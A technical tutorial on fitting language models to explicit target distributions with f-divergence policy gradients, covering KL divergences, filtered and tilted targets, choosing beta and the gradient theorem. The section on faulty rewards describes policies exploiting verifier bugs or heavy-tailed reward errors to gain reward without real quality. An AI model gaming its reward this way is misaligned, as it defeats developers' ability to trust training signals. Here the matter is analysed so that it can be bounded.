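# Fitting a language model to an explicit target distribution with f-divergence policy gradients

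## Language models as distributions, and what fitting one to a target means

Distribution matching is a way to fine-tune a language model by training it to produce texts with roughly the probabilities given by a target distribution, which developers write down to describe how the finished model should behave. They usually construct the target by starting from the distribution of an existing model, the base model, and shifting probability toward texts that earn a high reward or pass a check. In reinforcement learning, the more common approach, developers give each text a numerical reward and train the model to raise the average reward, without an explicit target distribution.

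There are many ways to measure how far a model is from its target, and the choice can affect how the trained model behaves. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient), a training method that works with a family of these measures called f-divergences. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) recently applied it to theorem proving in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, where they trained a model on proofs that a computer can check. Some theorems may have only rare, unusual proofs, and a model that always uses the same approach will miss them.

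### Sampling and scoring

A language model reads a prompt x and produces a text y one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Models built this way are autoregressive. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

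The last token is a marker that ends the text. If a three-token text has step probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Real texts are much longer and their probabilities are tiny (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰), so programs add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, so for texts of bounded length, the probabilities of all complete texts also sum to one. The model is therefore a probability distribution over texts. The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the "policy". When the prompt x is fixed, π(y) is short for π(y | x).

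Sampling a text from π and scoring a text under π both take little compute. We sample by drawing a token from the next-token probabilities, appending it, and repeating until we draw the end marker. We score a finished text by feeding it to the model and multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens.

A target distribution p usually allows only half of this. It comes as a non-negative score P(y) for each text, typically the base model's probability times a weight that depends on a reward or a check. Such a score function is an energy-based model. To turn scores into probabilities one divides by the normalizing constant Z, the sum of P(y) over all texts:

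p(y) = P(y) / Z

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just twenty tokens, so computing Z by summing the scores of all texts is infeasible. Z cancels in the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so we can tell that the target makes one text three times as likely as another without knowing how likely either is. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, point out that even knowing Z would not be enough to draw samples from p. Drawing the first token requires the total score of all texts that begin with each candidate token, and each later token requires another such set of totals for the prefix drawn so far.

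If the target keeps only texts that meet some condition, one can sample from it by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail. This takes many draws when the condition is rare. Go and colleagues worked with the condition that a text contain the word "Wikileaks", which occurs in about 8 texts per million, so one usable text would take about 125,000 draws. Training a policy to approximate p does the heavy computation once, during training, so sampling afterwards is fast. But some targets can't be learned this way. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, mention targets that depend on a cryptographic filter, where a program can check a finished sequence but no token-by-token model could feasibly learn to write one that passes.

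### The policy gradient, and where reward alone leads

Suppose first that there is no target, only a reward r(y), and the aim is a high average reward. The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It rests on one identity:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)], with y sampled from π

Here E is the average over sampled texts, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the log-probability of y fastest. A training step samples some texts, scores them, and moves the parameters toward making each text more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. If all the scores are positive, each sampled text contributes an update that would raise its own probability, but probabilities must sum to one, so texts with low scores lose probability to texts with high scores.

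The identity holds because the average reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all texts, only π(y) depends on the parameters, and ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y). The identity doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a compiler, a proof checker or a human rater can supply the scores.

If one text has a higher reward than all others, the policy that maximizes expected reward produces that text every time, because an average equals its largest value only when all the weight is on that value. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, few people would want a model that writes only the single best text.

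Korbak and colleagues argue in a footnote that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarization, where one could say the user needs only the single best output. They say that the distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and compare them do better. These reasons seem right to me, but they support keeping some spread and do not settle how much.

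Ties are a separate matter. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, a policy that always gives the same correct proof scores as high as one that gives a thousand different proofs. The objective is indifferent between them, and the course of training decides. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens in an idealized case, where the policy picks one of several outcomes through a softmax with one free parameter per outcome, and training follows the exact gradient. Write Aᵢ for the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the current average reward. Then

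d/dt log(πᵢ / πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

If two correct answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 and a wrong one has 0.4, the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have advantage 0.4. The log-ratio between the correct answers then grows at a rate of 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.16, so the more common one becomes relatively more common although the other is just as good. Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, which is too strong for this example because the advantages shrink toward zero as the wrong answer disappears. Solving the equation gives a ratio that grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of training time. In a real language model, texts also share parameters, so the result describes a tendency and cannot be used to predict which texts will keep their probability.

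Korbak and colleagues list several tasks where reward maximization made outputs less fluent or less varied, including translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), output diversity kept falling for as long as policy-gradient training ran without a penalty for moving away from the base model.

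### Two directions of KL divergence

Fitting a target needs a number that is zero when π equals p and grows as they come apart. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has two directions:

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) )

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

Forward KL is the average log ratio of a text's probability under the target to its probability under the policy, taken over texts drawn from the target. Reverse KL inverts the ratio and averages over texts drawn from the policy.

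Whether these numbers are finite depends on each distribution's support, the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. Forward KL is infinite if the target's support contains a text that the policy can never produce. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy can produce a text outside the target's support. A standard language model gives every text a probability above zero, so in practice the main concern is the second case, which occurs whenever the target rules out some texts completely.

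Two texts, A and B, are enough to show the asymmetry (natural logarithms throughout):

| Target: p(A), p(B) | Policy: π(A), π(B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | ∞ |

In the first two rows, the policy gives very little probability, and then none, to a text that makes up half the target. Forward KL rises from 1.61 to infinity, while reverse KL barely changes. In the last two rows, the policy gives half its probability to a text that has very low probability under the target, and then zero, so reverse KL rises to infinity instead.

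The literature calls forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region of high probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains that this contrast holds only when the policy cannot match the target exactly. A flexible enough policy, trained to the optimum, matches the target with either divergence.

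### The f-divergence family

Both KL divergences depend on the two distributions through the ratio π(y)/p(y). Statisticians in the 1960s generalized this by letting any convex function f with f(1) = 0 act on the ratio. The function f is the generator, and the divergence is

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y) / p(y) ) + f′(∞) · π(p = 0)

where the sum runs over the target's support. The second term handles texts outside it: π(p = 0) is the total probability that the policy gives them, and f′(∞) is the slope that f approaches at very large ratios. If the policy stays inside the target's support, the term vanishes.

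The generator f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. The generator f(t) = ½|1 − t| gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is 0.49 for the first row of the table, and swapping target and policy does not change it. The slope f′(∞) is infinite for reverse KL and ½ for total variation, so any probability the policy assigns to forbidden texts makes reverse KL infinite but adds only a bounded amount to total variation.

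Different papers may use different generators for the same divergence. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because both distributions sum to one and the extra terms cancel. The generator also depends on the order of the arguments. With the target written first, −log t would give reverse KL.

An f-divergence is never negative because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. When the policy stays inside the target's support, the average of π(y)/p(y) over texts drawn from p is 1, so this lower bound is f(1) = 0. Sason and Verdú (2015) state in *f-Divergence Inequalities* that if f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. This property makes the divergence usable as a training objective. Strict convexity at 1 means that f is not linear on any interval around 1, so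 a kink at that point is enough, as in total variation.

Without the condition, a divergence can be zero even when π differs from p. For example, f(t) = max(t − 2, 0) is convex and has f(1) = 0, but it is flat around 1. If the target gives A and B probability 0.5 each, the ratio π/p can't exceed 2, so this divergence is zero for every policy, including one that never produces B. Forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all meet the condition, so each is zero only at π = p. Minimizing them can therefore lead to different policies only when the policy can't match p exactly or training stops before it does.

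### Where the method came from

Parshakova and colleagues started from an energy-based model that they could score and wanted a policy that would sample from it. Treating the score P(y) as a reward would, they noted, tend to concentrate the policy on a few sequences. They minimized the forward KL to the target instead, and found that its gradient looks almost like REINFORCE:

−∇KL(p‖π) = (1/Z) · E[ (P(y) / π(y)) · ∇log π(y) ], with y sampled from π

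The ratio P(y)/π(y) replaces the reward, and the factor 1/Z only rescales the step size. Unlike a fixed reward, the ratio shrinks as the policy makes a text more likely. Once the policy equals the target, the ratio is the same for every text, so the updates average to zero.

Their experiments were small. The policies were LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and had to generate strings of 30 binary symbols containing a given pattern. Because the task was so simple, they could also sample directly from the target and train on those samples with supervised learning, which served as a benchmark. DPG came within 2% of that benchmark in cross-entropy on test strings, and its policies produced the pattern slightly more often. In these runs, DPG trained on samples from an older copy of the policy, because training on samples from the current one had converged poorly.

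Khalifa and colleagues applied the algorithm to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, for controlled text generation, where the developer wants the outputs to have some stated property. Their targets could set requirements both for each text (every text is about sports) and for the whole collection (half of the texts mention a female character). A reward on individual texts cannot express the second kind of requirement. Go and colleagues then extended the method from the forward KL to any f-divergence.

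The "distributional" in distributional policy gradient (DPG) refers to the distribution over texts. The method is easy to confuse with two others. In robotics and control, DPG usually means deterministic policy gradient, a method for policies that output a single action instead of a distribution over actions. "Distributional reinforcement learning" commonly refers to work by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, who model the full distribution of returns from a state, where standard methods estimate only the mean. Their goal is still a policy that maximizes reward.

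## Writing down the target distribution

In each of the targets below, the score P(y) is the base model's probability a(y) times a weight. Go and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference, each with its own form of weight:

| Target | Score P(y) | Suited to | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | a(y) · v(y) | a yes-or-no requirement on every text | a verifier v that returns 1 or 0 |
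| Tilted | a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) | a quality that comes in degrees | a reward r and a number β |
| Distributional | a(y) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)) | proportions across many texts | features φᵢ and the average each should have |

When the model answers prompts, each prompt has its own target and its own normalizing constant Z.

### The filtered target

Khalifa and colleagues filtered for texts that contain a given word, or that a classifier labels as clickbait. Go and colleagues filtered for news summaries with at least four named entities (such as people, places and organizations), all of which also appear in the source article. Kruszewski and colleagues used the proof checker of Lean, a formal language for mathematics, as their verifier.

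The normalizing constant of a filtered target is the sum of a(y) over all valid texts, which is the probability that a sample from the base model is valid. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes A₁ for this probability and A₀ = 1 − A₁ for the probability that a sample is invalid. Under the target, a valid text y has probability a(y)/A₁ and an invalid text has probability zero.

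Suppose the base model has four possible texts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the last two are valid, so A₁ = Z = 0.2. The last column gives the tilted target when valid texts receive a reward of 1 and invalid ones receive 0.

| Text | Base model | Valid? | Filtered target | Tilted target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.30 | no | 0 | 0.13 |
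| 3 | 0.15 | yes | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.05 | yes | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Validity | 0.20 | | 1 | 0.65 |

Text 3 is three times as likely as text 4 under the base model and under both targets, because each target multiplies the two probabilities by the same factor.

Many other distributions also produce only valid texts. One of them always produces text 3, and another splits its probability evenly between texts 3 and 4. The filtered target is the closest of all of them to the base model, as measured by KL(q‖a), and Dymetman's proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the filtered target and q any distribution that produces only valid texts. On valid texts a(y) = A₁ · p(y), so

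KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (A₁ · p(y)) ) = KL(q‖p) + log(1/A₁)

The last term does not depend on q. KL(q‖p) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the unique minimizer.

In the example, the divergence from the base model is log 5 ≈ 1.61 for the filtered target, 1.75 for the even split, and 1.90 for always producing text 3. Changing the odds between valid texts adds divergence without raising their total probability, so the closest distribution keeps the base model's odds.

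With the arguments in the other order, KL(a‖q) is infinite for every always-valid distribution q, because each one assigns zero probability to some texts that the base model can produce. It therefore can't be used to choose among them.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/A₁, so the target keeps the base model's relative frequencies among correct answers. In this sense, Kruszewski and colleagues are right that being closest to the base model guarantees that the target preserves all of the base model's diversity. But an answer that is rare among the base model's correct answers is just as rare among the target's. If the base model solves a problem half the time and finds one unusual proof once in a million samples, the target produces that proof twice in a million samples.

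### The tilted target and its Bayesian reading

A filter treats all passing texts alike, which is too crude for a quality such as helpfulness. Under the tilted target, increasing a text's reward by β multiplies its relative probability by e (about 2.7), so a smaller β increases the effect of a given difference in reward. Reward maximization with a KL penalty implicitly targets the same distribution.

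For a sentiment task, Go and colleagues set r(y) = log φ(y), where φ(y) is a probability from a sentiment classifier, and chose β = 0.1. The weight is then φ(y) to the tenth power. If two texts are equally probable under the original model, one scored 0.9 is about 357 times as probable under the target as one scored 0.5.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted target as the result of a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, a distribution over texts before any evidence about quality. The evidence is a yes-or-no event O, roughly "this text is as good as it should be", which has probability exp(r(y)/β) for text y. Probabilities can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. But adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged, so one can shift any reward that has an upper limit. Bayes' rule then gives

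P(y | O) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / P(O)

This is the tilted target, and Z is the prior probability of the evidence.

With a pass/fail reward, the evidence O can be read as a text passing an imperfect check. If the reward is shifted so that valid texts get 0 and invalid ones get −1, the check accepts every valid text and accepts an invalid one with probability exp(−1/β). The target is the distribution of the base model's texts that pass this check. At β = 0.5, exp(−1/β) is 0.135, so in the four-text example the check would accept 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.308 of the base model's texts. Of those, 0.2/0.308 = 0.65 would be valid, which is the validity in the table.

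*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes β as setting how strongly the model updates on the reward. A strong KL penalty means a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain. As β goes to zero, so does the probability that the tilted target gives to invalid texts, and Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the tilted target then converges to the filtered one. Dymetman also shows that the total variation distance between the two targets equals this probability, which is 0.35 in the example.

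The Bayesian reading explains why the target has this form, but it doesn't determine β. A developer can't work out from a helpfulness score how often the corresponding check would pass low-scoring responses, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

### Choosing β for a pass/fail reward

For a pass/fail reward, β translates directly into a validity. The tilt multiplies the score of every valid text by exp(1/β) and leaves invalid texts alone, so it multiplies the odds of a valid text by exp(1/β). If μ is the validity of the tilted target,

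μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) · A₁/A₀

Taking logarithms gives Dymetman's formula:

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( A₀/A₁ )

Suppose the aim is a validity of 0.9. If the base model passes 10% of the time, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so β must be 1/log 81, or about 0.23. If the base model passes half the time, the odds need to rise only by a factor of 9, and β is about 0.45. A base model that passes 90% of the time needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β.

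Dymetman concludes that holding β fixed across different base models mixes up the validity being aimed for with the strength of the base model, and suggests instead choosing μ, estimating A₁ by running the verifier on a batch of base-model samples, and computing β from the formula. A rough estimate of A₁ is enough. If it is wrong by a factor of two, a target meant to have validity 0.9 ends up between about 0.8 and 0.95.

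The same problem arises within one training run, because some prompts are harder than others. With the β that multiplies the odds by 81, the target's validity is 0.99 on a prompt where the base model succeeds half the time, but only 0.45 on one where it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A single β for all prompts therefore gives the target its lowest validity on the hardest prompts. The filtered target avoids this because its validity is 1 on every prompt that has a valid answer.

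Higher validity takes the target further from the base model. For a pass/fail reward, the divergence of the tilted target from the base model is

κ(μ) = μ log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/A₀ )

Individual texts don't appear in the formula because the tilt leaves the odds unchanged among valid texts and among invalid texts. Only the split between the two groups contributes. Some values, in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms):

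| Base validity A₁ | Cost of μ = 0.9 | Cost of μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The last column is the filtered target, for which the formula reduces to log(1/A₁), the constant from the closest-distribution proof. A fully valid target therefore has a finite KL divergence from the original model, even though no β above zero gives full validity.

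No distribution achieves the same validity more cheaply. If q is any distribution with average reward μ, and p is now the tilted target with that same average reward, then

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p) + μ/β − log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on q, so the minimum is again at q = p. This argument works for any reward, pass/fail or graded, as long as Z is finite.

### Fitting a target to proportions

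Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies and found that only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They wanted half to be about women. This requirement applies to the whole collection, so a filter doesn't help.

They therefore described each text y by features φᵢ(y), which are numbers computed from the text, for instance 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if not. They chose the distribution closest to the base model in KL(·‖a) among all those in which every feature has its required average. By a standard theorem of information geometry, this distribution is unique and has the form a(y) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), or is a limit of such distributions. A positive λᵢ makes texts with feature i more common, and a negative λᵢ makes them rarer.

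With a single yes-or-no feature, the formula for β already gives the answer, with λ in place of 1/β. Going from 7.4% to 50% takes λ = log(0.926/0.074) = 2.53, so each biography of a woman gets about 12.5 times its original weight. With several features there is usually no such formula, because the features overlap and changing one λᵢ shifts the averages of the others. Khalifa and colleagues fit all the λᵢ together by a numerical procedure:

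1. Sample a large number of texts from the base model (20,000 in their experiments) and compute the features of each.
2. For a candidate set of λᵢ, give each sampled text the weight w = exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ).
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature, Σ wφᵢ / Σ w, with both sums over the sampled texts. This estimates the feature's average under the target, a technique called self-normalized importance sampling.
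4. Adjust the λᵢ by gradient descent to bring these averages closer to the required values, and stop when the sum of squared errors falls below 0.01.

Fitting the λᵢ reuses the same sampled texts, so it requires no further generation and no training of the language model. The fit is less reliable when a feature is rare. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 40% of biographies being about scientists, up from 1.5%. In a sample of 20,000, only about 300 texts would be about scientists, and they would have to make up 40% of the total weight.

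The stopping rule is also loose. For a single feature, a squared error of 0.01 allows the proportion to be off by 0.1, so a target meant to contain 50% women could contain between 40% and 60%. The trained model reached about 36%, and part of that shortfall may come from error in λ rather than from the training.

The same form can include requirements that every text must meet. In four experiments, Khalifa and colleagues asked for biographies only of people in one profession, half of them women. If every text must have a feature, the feature's average must be exactly 1. That would need an infinite λᵢ, but a large finite value comes close.

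Once the λᵢ are fixed, every text has a definite weight, as in a tilted target with Σ λᵢφᵢ(y) in place of r(y)/β. But the right λᵢ depend on the base model's initial proportions, so developers who switch base models have to refit them.

### When the reward is wrong

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways this approach can fail. The target may not capture what people want, or the policy may not match the target. Better training helps only with the second. Suppose text 4 in the example passes only because of a bug in the verifier. The filtered target raises the probability of text 4 from 0.05 to 0.25, and a policy that matches the target perfectly will produce it a quarter of the time.

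Errors of this kind are hard to avoid. The check for news summaries passes a summary that names the right people but makes false statements about them. For reward models, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, it also isn't clear that there is one correct set of preferences to learn. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

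With a tilted target, β limits how much probability a wrongly rewarded text can gain. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, so no text can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. In the example, this cap is 7.4 at β = 0.5, and the faulty text rises to 0.16 instead of the 0.25 it reaches under the filter. At β = 1 it rises only to 0.10. But a larger β weakens the effect of correct rewards as well as wrong ones, so the probability of the correct text 3 also falls, from 0.75 under the filter to 0.49 at β = 0.5 and 0.30 at β = 1. Text 3 stays three times as likely as the faulty text at every β because the verifier gives both the same reward.

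A similar bound covers errors in a graded reward. If the reward is off by at most ε on every text, each probability in the target is off by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 55 at β = 0.05.

The filtered target also has a cap, 1/A₁, but this cap gives little protection on hard problems. If the base model passes the verifier once in a thousand attempts, and half of those passes exploit a bug, then exploits make up half of the target distribution.

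These bounds on the tilted target require the reward, or at least its error, to be bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error, and studies whether a KL penalty protects the true value when the error is unbounded. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet their outputs are no better than the base model's. Such a policy produces texts with an error of about t with probability c/t, which adds roughly c to the average reward. The KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, because such texts are not especially rare under the base model.

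The tilted target's normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model. If the reward is heavy-tailed under that model, Z is infinite for every β and the target doesn't exist. With a finite set of texts, Z is always finite, but a few texts with extreme rewards can still dominate the target.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises the expected true value without limit. They add that independence seems to fail in practice, so the theorem only weakly supports making β very small.

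Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This evidence covers one fairly small reward model, and they warn that future sources of reward could behave differently. They note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A pass/fail verifier gives bounded rewards, so only ordinary errors remain, as with text 4.

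## The policy gradient for any f-divergence

To train a policy π toward a target p, we need the gradient of a divergence between the two. We can score texts under p but can't sample from it, so we have to estimate the gradient from texts that π generates.

### Forward KL by importance sampling

The forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y)

The first sum does not depend on the policy's parameters. The negative gradient, which points in the direction in which the divergence falls fastest, is therefore

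−∇KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) · ∇log π(y)

This is the average of ∇log π(y) over texts drawn from the target. To turn it into an average over the policy's own texts, multiply and divide each term by π(y):

Σ p(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) · (p(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y) = E[ (p(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y) ], with y sampled from π

This is importance sampling, which Khalifa and colleagues also used, in its self-normalized form, to fit the λᵢ. It weights each sample by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the policy. If a text is four times as likely under the target as under the policy, it appears in the policy's samples a quarter as often as it would in the target's, and a weight of 4 corrects for this. The method fails if the policy can never produce a text that has nonzero probability under the target, because that text will never be sampled and weighted.

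Writing p as P/Z gives the DPG formula of Parshakova and colleagues. From here on, w stands for p(y)/π(y). The policy underproduces a text when w is above 1 and overproduces it when w is below 1.

### The theorem and its proof

The derivation above relied on the logarithm, which separates π from p. Go and colleagues proved that a similar formula holds for every f-divergence:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E[ f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇log π(y) ], with y sampled from π

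The theorem requires that the policy's support either contains the target's support at every parameter setting or does not change with the parameters. A standard language model meets both conditions, since its softmax output layer gives every token a probability above zero. If p(y) = 0, the ratio π/p is infinite, and f′ at that point means the limiting slope f′(∞).

The proof starts from the earlier definition of the divergence, with the texts that the policy can't produce split off into a term of their own:

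D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f( π(y)/p(y) ) + f(0) · p(π = 0) + f′(∞) · π(p = 0)

The sum now runs only over texts that both distributions can produce, and p(π = 0) is the target's total probability on texts that the policy can't produce.

1. The middle term has zero gradient. Under the first condition p(π = 0) is always zero. Under the second, the set of texts that the policy can't produce never changes, and p doesn't depend on the parameters, so p(π = 0) is constant.
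2. For each text in the sum, the chain rule gives p · f′(π/p) · ∇(π/p). Since p is constant, ∇(π/p) equals ∇π/p, the two factors of p cancel, and f′(π/p) · ∇π remains.
3. Substituting ∇π = π · ∇log π turns the sum into Σ π · f′(π/p) · ∇log π.
4. The last term of the definition has gradient f′(∞) · Σ ∇π, where the sum runs over texts outside the target. The same substitution gives Σ π · f′(∞) · ∇log π.
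5. With f′(π/p) read as f′(∞) wherever p is zero, the sums from steps 3 and 4 have the same form. Together they cover every text that the policy can produce, so they add up to the average in the theorem.

For f(t) = −log t, the derivative is −1/t, so f′(π/p) is −p/π, and the theorem again gives the importance-sampling result. For reverse KL, f′(∞) is infinite, so the formula gives no usable gradient when the target assigns some texts zero probability.

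The generator for total variation has a kink at 1, where f′ does not exist. In practice, training can ignore this. With more than one parameter, the settings that put a given text exactly on the kink usually form a surface, which has zero volume, so training will almost never land on one. Go and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that these settings are countable, which is not quite right, because a surface has uncountably many points.

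When the model answers prompts, the objective is the average divergence over prompts, and the theorem applies to each prompt separately.

Apart from its sign, the formula is REINFORCE with −f′(π(y)/p(y)) as the reward. Go and colleagues call this number a pseudo-reward because it changes with the policy. Each training step samples a text y, computes its pseudo-reward, and holds that number constant while differentiating log π(y). Because log π(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the same pseudo-reward multiplies every token's gradient.

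### Why the derivative of f appears

A text y contributes p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y)) to the divergence. As π(y) increases, this contribution changes at the rate f′(π(y)/p(y)). The gradient depends on this rate rather than on the size of the contribution.

It is easy to arrive at a different answer. Let g(w) = w · f(1/w). When the policy can produce every text in the target, the divergence is an average over the policy's own samples:

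D_f(π‖p) = E[ g(w(y)) ], with y sampled from π

This looks like an expected cost, which suggests running REINFORCE with −g(w) as the reward. But the REINFORCE identity assumes a reward that does not depend on the parameters, and w contains π. The product rule gives two terms:

∇E[ g(w) ] = E[ g(w) · ∇log π + ∇g(w) ]

Since w = p/π, ∇w = −w · ∇log π, so ∇g(w) = −w · g′(w) · ∇log π. The total weight on ∇log π is g(w) − w · g′(w). Substituting the definition of g cancels the terms in f and leaves f′(1/w) = f′(π/p). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains this identity and a short proof of the theorem.

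The two terms can differ greatly. For forward KL, g(w) is w log w, so the mistaken reward is −w log w. If the policy produces a text 25 times less often than it should, then w = 25 and the text would get a reward of about −80 instead of the correct pseudo-reward of +25. Training would then make it even rarer.

*OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this mistake in on-policy distillation, where a student model generates texts and learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on them. Common practice is to use −g as a fixed reward. This is harmless for reverse KL, because g(w) is −log w, so the missing part −w · g′(w) is the constant 1, and constants have no effect on the average gradient. With forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, the uncorrected runs fell below the student's starting score on competition mathematics and to 0% on a tool-use task. With the correct weight,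 the average mathematics score rose from 38.4% to 46.4% for forward KL and 48.9% for Jensen–Shannon, close to the 49.0% that reverse KL reached with or without the correction. These scores are from the best checkpoint of each run, and all the students came from one model family. The results show that the mistake can ruin a run, but they are weak evidence of how f-DPG would perform, because the ratios in these experiments compare single tokens, while f-DPG compares whole texts.

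The opposite mistake is to keep only ∇g(w). This happens when a program applies automatic differentiation to a sampled estimate of the divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, studied this mistake for a KL penalty toward a reference model, which takes the place of p. For reverse KL, ∇g(w) is ∇log π, whose average is zero, so the penalty adds noise but no pull toward the reference model. Another popular estimate of reverse KL, −log w + w − 1, has the correct average, but differentiating it gives the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, among those that may contain such errors.

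### The earlier result

The weight itself is older than f-DPG. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, derived it for variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one that is easy to sample from. They put the target first, as D_f(p‖π), and proved that for differentiable f

∇D_f(p‖π) = −E[ ρ(w) · ∇log π(y) ], where ρ(w) = w · f′(w) − f(w)

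Swapping the arguments of an f-divergence exchanges the generators f and g, so the paper's f is the g of the previous derivation. Therefore −ρ(w) equals g(w) − w · g′(w), and the two formulas agree.

Go and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but describe their theorem as more general because it does not require the support of either distribution to contain the other's. They call this crucial for language models, where a policy can easily produce a text that the target excludes. The extension is smaller than this suggests, because taking a limit in the earlier result already gives the right weight for such a text. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the text has w = 0, and the limit of −ρ(w) as w → 0 is the f′(∞) of Go and colleagues. Their paper does state and prove this case explicitly, which makes it clear when the weight is finite, and it applies the result to language models.

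### Five pseudo-rewards

The entries for the first four divergences come from Go and colleagues, and those for the α-family from Kruszewski and colleagues:

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Pseudo-reward, with w = p/π | f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log w − 1 | ∞ |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(1 − t) | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | log 2 |
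| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)) | (w^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) | 1/(1 − α) |

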